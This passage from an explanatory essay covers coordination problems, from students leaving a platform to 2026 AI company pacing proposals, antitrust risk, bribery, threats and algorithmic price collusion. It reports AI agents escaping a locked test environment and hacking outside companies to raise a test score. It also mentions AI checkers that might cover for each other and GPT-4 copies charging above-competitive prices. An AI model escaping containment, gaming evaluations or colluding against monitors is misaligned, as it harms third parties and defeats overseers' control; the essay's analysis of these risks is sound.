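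The 60 students could let a program close their accounts on the agreed day and hold their deposits until the end of term. The program would need a way to check that nobody had rejoined. Once it returned the deposits, students in the prisoner's dilemma version would be as tempted to rejoin as before.

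## The race between AI companies as a test

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, and many of their employees said that no company could easily slow down alone. The students in the running example would say much the same about their platform. But the companies have far more at stake, and American competition law may forbid them from signing an assurance contract.

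### Whether the companies are trapped

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for it, because a company that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat. But acting alone also loses in a stag hunt, where a hunter needs others' help to catch the stag. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a company that was sure its rivals had slowed would use the chance to pull ahead, and a stag hunt if it would slow as well.

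*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This cooperative answer is weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give it. The company wouldn't have to act on its promise until its rivals had stopped. The temptation to break the promise would be large, since roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios.

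Even companies that all preferred to slow down together might not manage it. Suppose there are five companies and, to use invented figures, slowing is worth 10 more to each than racing if the other four also slow, but 40 less if even one of them secretly races. A company should then slow only if it thinks the chance that all four others will slow is above 80 per cent. If it thinks each of them is 95 per cent reliable, independently of the others, that chance is 81 per cent, which is barely enough. If it thinks each is 90 per cent reliable, the chance is 66 per cent, and it should keep racing. With two more rivals, even 95 per cent reliability would be too low.

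Some people don't want a slower pace. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, spread the argument that a slowdown would only let adversaries catch up, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). A company that agrees with him is not stuck at a pace it doesn't want.

Those who do favour slowing disagree about how and when to do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause as soon as possible (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's direction was right but the details needed working out. In a July company statement, OpenAI put the need for pacing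 "at some point in the future" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The companies therefore look like one of the mixed groups described earlier. Some of their leaders say they are trapped, most would be tempted to break a joint promise, and they haven't agreed on what to promise.

### February to July 2026

In February Anthropic changed its scaling policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more powerful models, and made some of its promised restraint conditional on what its rivals did.

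On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. An assurance contract between companies would need the same terms.

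On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. This shows that a company can pause alone when it has an urgent problem of its own, but not that it could stay paused while its rivals continue.

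A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

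The list had 1,134 signers on 28 July, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day as *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reported the same total that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count passed 1,200 on 29 July and had reached 1,386 by 19 September.

The statement was an open letter that set no threshold and didn't hold names back until enough people had signed. Signers could stay anonymous. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but a hesitant colleague can't learn from it who would support her. Nearly a quarter of the early signers stayed anonymous, even though Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed under their own names.

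John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. That common knowledge is fairly limited, because the signers want the option to slow down but some of them may never want to use it. The Decoder reported that some signers had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

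### A pledge to stop work

A proposal posted online in May asked much more of researchers. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N colleagues at every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would come first, to find out what terms people might accept. The proposal was inspired by biologists who voluntarily halted work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

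The separate threshold for each company protects signers from crippling their own employer while its rivals carry on, but it also lets one reluctant workforce block everybody. The proposal suggested seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21 per cent. Without the two Chinese companies, it would rise to 33 per cent, but researchers elsewhere may then refuse to sign because Chinese development would continue.

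A website would publish a running tally of pledges at each company, with letters in place of company names, perhaps 27 at company A and 98 at company B. Signers would know when the walkout was near, and the public would see how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, even if the threshold was never met. The tally would be less useful for recruiting. A researcher who saw company A lagging wouldn't know which of her friends to call, and 27 pledges could be half of a small research team or a tiny fraction of a large one.

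Somebody also has to check that the signers work where they say they do. The obvious way is to email their work addresses, but employers may be able to read those messages, and according to the proposal, no method is free of risk. Weak checks would also be dangerous, because false pledges at one company could trigger a walkout that its real employees never join. Signers who change jobs would have to withdraw their pledges. As with conditional disclosure, a divided key could protect the stored list.

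Secrecy ends on the day of the walkout in any case. A company would find it hard to dismiss half its researchers, but it could still single out the organisers. Foreign researchers are in a weaker position. A researcher on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job, so she might have to leave the country before a three-month walkout ended. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

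The pledge also leaves a strong temptation to free-ride. Once hundreds of colleagues have walked out, one more researcher who leaves gives up her salary and barely changes the pace of development. A refund bonus wouldn't help much, because these signers would need money when the pledge succeeds. A fund for lost wages and legal fees might do more.

Companies could also replace the people who left, partly with AI. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. If progress comes to depend more on computing power than on researchers, a walkout will slow it less. The proposal's author accepted that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect. The author couldn't organise the pledge and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up.

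### September to December 2026

By mid-August the companies still had no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

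Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This was coordination of a kind, since one company first took a step it could safely take alone and a rival followed.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation under which the companies would press ahead. The accord made some checks more likely but did not make any company slow down.

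Secrecy soon limited what the outside checks could make public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic had slowed would have to trust METR without seeing much of the evidence.

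The companies also need an agreed way to measure pace. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on one candidate measure, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that each company wait to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. If the companies chose the same numbers, the limits could work as focal points, like the assistant's date of 1 March.

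Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with his company's own record and some reservations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The score leaves out the second stage of training, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could presumably stay within the limit while still improving its models in that stage, much as the selfish agents kept to their contracts while putting in less effort.

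A limit on computing power has a similar weakness, because companies could relabel capabilities work as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests counting doubtful uses of computing power as capabilities work, since missing some of that work does more harm than counting too much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three further indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

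By early December, companies had tried outside evaluators and published some measurements. The common limits were still a proposal, as were the legal speed limits Amodei called for in his second essay. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and says the companies are likely to find it hard to agree.

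### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one of these. Felstead compares three designs for a pause, which differ in how firmly the companies bind themselves.

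| Design | Assurance for rivals | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A company decides alone to pause | Little | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | More | Intermediate |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | Most | High, because a court might condemn it outright |

The middle design is based on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. An auditor tests new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have met agreed safety standards. The companies have no contract with one another, which makes the design easier to defend. But one company's failed test stops another company's work, so a court could treat the arrangement as a joint restraint.

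Verification, a duty to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A good motive may not be a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered public safety, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

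On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they said could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a legal waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

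These are allegations, and endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to withhold a product. But the plaintiffs cite the same statements that would reassure rivals. Each company would adopt Pachocki's limits for itself, which is closer to deciding alone, but a plaintiff could describe those limits as another offer for rivals to accept. The researchers' pledge would at least not be a contract between companies.

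A law that required every developer to stop at a stated danger level would largely remove the problem, because developers would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would weigh case by case. The companies have instead asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

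### What AI could contribute

The companies' steps in 2026 relied on human evaluators and public statements. AI systems might help in two further ways, but both are conjecture.

One is to compare offers that the companies don't want to reveal. A company that publicly names the longest delay it would accept may tell its rivals how strong it thinks its position is. Suppose that four companies instead give their terms to a neutral mediator in secret:

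| Company | Longest delay it would accept | Others who must join |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 2 |
| B | 4 months | 2 |
| C | 3 months | 2 |
| D | 1 month | 3 |

The mediator can run the elimination procedure for each length of delay. At four months only A and B remain, and neither has the two partners it needs. At three months A, B and C can delay together, and at one month all four can. The mediator reports these two options without revealing that A would have accepted six months. The companies still have to choose between the longer delay and the one that includes all four of them.

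Ordinary software could do this calculation. AI would be more useful if the offers came in different forms, with one company willing to cap its computing power and another willing to postpone a release. It could look for trades between them, as it might for students who disagree about a platform and a date. But a company that wanted the others to slow down without it could demand impossible terms, as a student can in the free-riding version. The mediator would also probably face at least the same legal doubts as a shared auditor.

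AI could also check compliance without spreading secrets. An inspecting model might run inside a company's own systems, read its training records, report only whether the company was within the limit, and then be erased. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would largely disappear, because the model, unlike METR's staff, would not retain what it had read.

The inspector would still have access only to the records it was given, and a company could train a model on computers it hadn't declared. Rivals would also have to trust the inspecting model, which one of them may well have built. The companies want time because they can't yet reliably understand and control their most capable models, so the inspector would have to be simple or well tested enough that those worries didn't apply to it. The easiest first trial would be on a minor commitment whose result human evaluators could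 check.

### Doubts about motives and about China

Many critics don't believe the companies want what they say they want. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The political scientist David Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

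Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale and cited safety. That looks like a costly signal, although the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may not have left it short of money. Sacks's dare is a poor test because a company that really was trapped would also refuse to slow down alone. Karpf's example is a better test because a company can delay a share sale without giving its rivals a technical lead. A company can want both a slower race and protection from newcomers, so its motives don't show whether the trap is real, but they do give outsiders a reason to insist that someone else write the rules.

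The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes its rivals to race harder while its own safety standards are still far too low.

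China is the hardest problem for any plan that starts with American companies. Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than a year, a domestic slowdown can't provide that much time unless something also slows China. He therefore wants to keep restrictions on exports of AI technology. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so an international deal is probably necessary.

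China's cooperation is far from certain. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic". That reaction is understandable if the same American companies want to slow down together and keep advanced chips from China. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step toward cooperation.

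Lifland would have American developers pause first to show that they are serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This limits what they risk by going first, and an assurance contract would remove that risk altogether. But China would also know that the pause would end if talks failed, so the plan's success depends largely on whether Chinese leaders fear an uncontrolled race more than they value the chance to catch up.

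## Bribery, collusion and coercion with the same tools

In September 2026, consumers sued four AI companies, alleging that what the companies called a safety measure was a conspiracy. Both descriptions could be right, because a group can escape a bad equilibrium at the expense of people outside it. Contracts, pledges, mediators and binding programs work for any group with any goal. They can help 100 students leave a platform, but they can also keep the students there or help landlords raise the rent.

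### Who agrees and who loses

If 60 students leave together and the other 40 hardly notice, the 60 have coordinated voluntarily and harmed nobody. Bribery, collusion and coercion can look much the same to an outsider.

Collusion is voluntary coordination among insiders at the expense of outsiders. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that the word usually means secret cooperation, often in breach of a law or rule. The definition here requires neither secrecy nor rule-breaking, because an open and legal agreement can harm outsiders just as much. In bribery, an outsider pays individual members of a group to act against an interest they all share. Coercive coordination means getting a group to act together by threatening or punishing those who refuse.

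| | Who agrees | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coordination | Everyone who moves | Nobody | 60 students leave and the rest don't mind |
| Collusion | The insiders | Outsiders | Local shops agree to charge students more |
| Bribery | Each member, separately, with an outsider | The group | The platform pays students to stay |
| Coercive coordination | Those who make the threat | Anyone who would rather have refused | Organisers threaten to humiliate students who stay |

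The table shows who gets hurt, but not who is to blame. In the earlier example, 60 students gained 600 by leaving and the other 40 lost 800. That fits the definition of collusion, but most people would hesitate to call it that, because the 40 have no right to their classmates' company. Consent matters too, since a fine for breaking a promise is a commitment device if the student agreed to it in advance and coercion if she never did.

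### When the law does the coordinating

Democratic law coordinates people by coercion, but gives them a say in it. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, defended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and gave taxes as an example. Unlike an assurance contract, a law binds people who didn't agree to it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a fine of 6 for staying would make leaving the better choice whatever the others did. All 100 students would then leave, including any who had hoped to stay behind with the better service. But a majority can vote for a move that harms the minority more than it benefits the majority.

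Australia has tried something like this with social media. Since December 2025 it has required platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms, not children, face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum. Hardin's phrase doesn't fit well, since the children affected can't vote. According to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), the government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age, which makes the ban look more like parental authority than a bargain among equals.

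Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s had modest early results. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the online safety regulator's first figures. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March, but the share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the ban still had them or had opened new ones, which the regulator blamed on weak age checks. The follow-up survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The regulator compared the results with an earlier survey, not with children who faced no ban, so other causes may have contributed to the change.

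A child who obeyed the ban in March still had about four in five of her peers on social media, so she was in much the same position as the first student to leave. A ban solves a coordination problem only if enforcement gets enough people to leave that the rest can leave without missing out, and Australia's hadn't done so within three months. Enforcement may have improved since. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that, according to Meta, the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year, but a count of accounts doesn't show how many children opened new ones.

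### A bribe that costs nothing

Now suppose the students are back in the coordination version, and everyone would gain 10 if all of them left. The old platform promises to pay 11 to every student who stays if at least 59 others leave.

| What one student gets | Fewer than 59 others leave | 59 or more others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | −5 | 10 |
| Stays, no promise | 0 | 0 |
| Stays, platform has promised 11 | 0 | 11 |

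Staying is now better in both columns, so all 100 students stay. The condition for payment is therefore never met, and the platform pays nothing. Each student loses the 10 they could have had. The promise has turned their coordination problem into nearly the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with 11 in place of 12.

An organiser who wants the students to leave can use the same method. She promises 6 to every student who leaves if fewer than 59 others do. A student who leaves then gets 1 instead of −5 if the exodus fails, and 10 if it succeeds, so leaving is better than staying either way. All 100 leave, so the organiser pays nothing either.

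Monderer and Tennenholtz proved in *K-Implementation* (2004) that this symmetry is general. An outsider who can only promise payments can steer rational players to a chosen outcome at no cost if and only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. "All stay" and "all leave" are both equilibria in the coordination version, so either side can get the outcome it wants without paying anything if it is the only one making promises, whether or not that outcome is good for the students.

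The theorem assumes that the outsider can see what everyone did and that the players trust it to pay. The platform can easily see who has left, but earning the students' trust is harder, because if exactly 59 left, it would owe 11 to each of the other 41, or 451 in total. A student who is sure the others are leaving should stay only if she thinks the platform is more than 91 per cent likely to pay. If the platform promised 22 instead, that threshold would fall to 45 per cent. The platform expects to pay neither sum, so promising more costs it nothing extra unless students find the larger promise harder to believe.

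### The bribe against a refund bonus

An ordinary assurance contract doesn't protect the students. The platform can promise 11 to every student who doesn't sign, payable if at least 59 others sign. A student who refuses then gets the same as a signer when the contract would fail and 1 more when it would succeed, so she has no reason to sign. If every student reasons this way, nobody signs and the platform again pays nothing.

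A refund bonus changes this. Suppose a sponsor pays 1 to each signer if the contract fails.

| What one student gets | Fewer than 59 others sign | 59 or more others sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1 | 10 |
| Doesn't sign | 0 | 11 |

Each student now wants to sign if fewer than 59 others sign, and to refuse if exactly 59 others do. If nobody chooses at random, the only equilibria have exactly 59 signers, one short of the threshold. Everyone stays on the platform, the sponsor owes 59 and the platform owes 451.

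The students may not be able to arrange which 59 sign. If each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 59 per cent in equilibrium, and the contract succeeds about 47 per cent of the time. The platform then pays about 225 on average and the sponsor about 30. Without the bribe, all 100 students would have signed.

The bonus makes sabotage expensive, but the platform can lower the cost by making different offers to different students. It needs to keep the number of signers below 60. If it pays 41 students not to sign and the other 59 sign, each of the 41 could complete the contract herself and gain 10, so the platform would have to pay each of them more than 10, or over 410 in total. If it pays 42 students instead, only 58 others sign, so none of the 42 could complete the contract alone, and each gives up only the bonus of 1 by refusing. The platform can promise each of them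 1.1 if the contract has fewer than 59 other signatures and 11 if it has 59 or more. Since only 58 others sign, it pays each of the 42 students 1.1, or about 46 in total.

The old platform can therefore cut its bill by almost nine-tenths by buying one more student than it needs. The sponsor can respond with a larger bonus, but each increase of 1 adds about 42 to the platform's bill and 58 to the sponsor's. A larger pool of potential signers is a better defence. If 200 students wanted to leave and the new platform still needed only 60, the old platform would have to buy 142.

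### How to split a group, and what makes it harder

The political economist Ernesto Dal Bó described the same weakness in voting. *Bribing Voters* (2007) showed that outsiders can manipulate a committee for free if they can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

In his example, three neighbours own a green space and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. Each would lose 10 if the sale went through. The developer promises each of them 11 for a "yes" vote, but only if exactly one other neighbour also votes "yes". If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome and she gets no bribe. If they split, she gains 11 and loses 10 by voting "yes", and gets 0 by voting "no". Voting "yes" is never worse and sometimes better, so all three do it. No vote is then decisive, and the developer gets the land without paying any bribes.

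A sole owner of the land would have demanded at least enough money to cover her loss. The committee is cheaper to corrupt because each member can tell herself that her vote probably won't matter. Dal Bó then works out how the price changes with the rules.

| Rule | Least the developer must pay |
|---|---|
| It can reward decisive votes differently | 0 |
| It can pay each neighbour only for her own vote | 20 |
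| Votes are secret, so it can pay only for the result | Just over 20 |
| Any neighbour can insist on a unanimous vote | 30 |

Secret voting sets a price, but the price may still be too low to cover the neighbours' losses. A developer who stood to gain 25 would pay slightly more than 20 for a sale that cost the neighbours 30. Requiring unanimity fixes this, but it also lets any one person block a good sale.

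Secrecy would help the students in the same way. If the platform could see only whether the contract had succeeded, and the sponsor offered no bonus, the platform would have to promise 41 students more than 10 each if the contract failed, or over 410 in total, and this time it would have to pay. Conditional disclosure could hide who had signed but not who had closed an account, so the accounts would have to close together, before the platform could make offers to students who were wavering.

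Dal Bó also finds that a promise among the neighbours to vote "no" helps only if it is enforced. If every neighbour who votes "yes" has to pay those who vote "no", the neighbours can raise the cost of bribing them to everything the developer stands to gain. The students could likewise require a deposit that anyone who stayed would forfeit, and a deposit above 1 would cancel the platform's promise of 11. The platform could promise more in reply, but the larger promise would be less believable.

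Businesses have used similar methods on their customers. A company can keep out a rival by signing enough buyers to exclusive contracts that the rival has too few left to survive. Each buyer who signs makes refusal less useful for the rest. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that a seller who can make its offers depend on everyone's answers does best by arranging the worst possible outcome for anyone who refuses alone. This power weakens in large groups if a few people fail to answer for unrelated reasons, such as a lost letter, because the seller can no longer make everything depend on one person's reply. The platform's promise of 11 doesn't have this weakness, because staying would still be best for the other students if a few left by mistake.

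Better communication might help people defeat such schemes. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, tested this with people in a laboratory. A leader could take money from one participant and share it with another, and the two could stop this only by resisting together. They resisted successfully 15 per cent of the time when they could send only restricted messages, and 58 per cent of the time when they could write freely. Being able to write freely mattered more than having several chances to state their intentions.

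Communication within a group can also prompt an outsider to try to divide it. In Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion*, a seller offered buyers exclusive contracts. When the seller had to treat all buyers alike, buyers who could talk to each other were harder to lock in and got better terms. When the seller could make them different offers, it more often tried to split buyers who could talk, and the exclusion rate rose. An AI system could presumably write 100 different offers as easily as one, so a platform using one might not need to treat its users alike.

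Banning unequal offers is one possible response. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that such a ban reduces how many people the seller can sign up when each person is more willing to accept if others do, and has little effect otherwise. The students' assistants could also compare offers. But making offers public doesn't always help the victims. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that some schemes for splitting a group work only if everyone can see the offers. A student who doesn't know what the platform has promised the others can't conclude that they will stay. Secret offers also weakened the seller in Landeo and Spier's experiment.

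### Threats that nobody can take back

Threats follow the same arithmetic as promises. If somebody could take 6 from every student who stayed, each student would do better to leave, even alone, because leaving alone would lose her only 5. All 100 would leave, and nobody would pay the penalty. Similarly, a platform able to take 11 from anyone who left could keep all 100 without penalizing anyone.

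Promises and threats have different effects when people want different things. A student who would be 20 worse off by leaving can turn down the organiser's promise of 6 and stay. A threat to take 21 from her if she stays would force her to leave, and she would be 20 worse off than if nobody had threatened her.

Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually leaves the person who made it worse off, so victims can hope that it is a bluff. They lose that hope if a program will carry out the punishment automatically. Hammond and colleagues therefore call commitment "dual-use". Extortion depends on promises as well as threats. A victim of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, is more likely to pay if the attacker can prove that payment will unlock them. The attacker could do so with the same devices that would let a student trust an unknown classmate.

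A threat that nobody can cancel may also be carried out by mistake. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead or disabled. Such a system deters an enemy because people can't easily stop it, but that also makes a false alarm very dangerous. Leaving a person in charge doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

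Two parties can also commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out.

Suppose two systems are dividing 100. They would split it evenly if neither locked in a demand, and will get nothing if both lock in 60. If only one locks in 60, the other does best to accept 40. Locking in therefore gains a system 10 if the other hasn't done so and loses it 40 if the other has, so it makes sense only if the chance that the other has already locked in is below one in five. But a system that locks in first, and lets the other see this in time, takes no risk. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, which leaves each less time to check whether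 the other has already locked in.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that two very capable systems can still disagree about what is fair or whether a threat is a bluff. People already disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers are usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems trained by different companies might also learn different standards of fairness, and each might have committed to rejecting any offer below its own.

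One proposed remedy is to make failed talks less harmful without changing what either side demands. The two sides could agree to accept the result of a simulated fight if talks break down, instead of having a real one. Both would then be better off than after a real fight, whatever they had demanded. However, a party that knows failure will be less harmful may demand more, so the other should agree only if it can verify that the demands haven't risen. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its staff have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about such arrangements, though it has yet to build formal tests.

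### Prices that software sets

Competing landlords would all earn more if none of them undercut the others, but each can fill more flats by doing it. Everyone else wants them to stay in this trap. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. That December the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost tenants in the buildings that used it an average of $70 a month. The estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

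RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old, and accept an outside monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Landlords and other defendants had agreed to pay over $140 million to settle a separate lawsuit by tenants.

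These terms deal with shared data, but programs may be able to keep prices high without it. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they still earned roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

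Language models can do this without a long period of trial and error. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, where the best price for a cartel was about 30 per cent above the competitive one. They told each copy to maximise its own long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Pairs of copies charged well above the competitive price. When reminded that lower prices usually sell more units, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

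Both experiments used simulated customers and few sellers, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so they don't show how much today's systems would raise prices in a real market. They do show why competition law may be hard to apply. Higher prices hurt customers whether or not the sellers agreed on them, but the law mainly targets agreements, and Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to say whether a simple pricing program intends anything, let alone whether it has agreed to something.

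Some kinds of cooperation are unwelcome even when no customer is involved. Several methods for making AI safer have one system check another's work, and these methods may fail if the two systems learn to cover for each other.

### Supporters who don't exist

Assurance contracts and pledges depend on an honest count. In the earlier case of 80 pledges, real students keep their word 90 per cent of the time. Even if some of those pledges are fake, a student should leave only when the chance that at least 59 others will leave is above one in three.

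| Fake pledges among the 80 | Chance that at least 59 others leave |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 15 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

A few fake pledges do little harm because the organiser has collected more pledges than the plan needs. The plan collapses between 10 and 20 fakes. The old platform might add fakes so that the real students leave, find themselves alone and never try again. An impatient organiser might add them to make the total look large and attract real supporters, but she could do the same damage.

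Fraud of this kind is older than language models. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on an American internet regulation in 2017 were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million of them under invented names. Many of the fakes could be recognized by their identical or clumsy wording, which language models can avoid.

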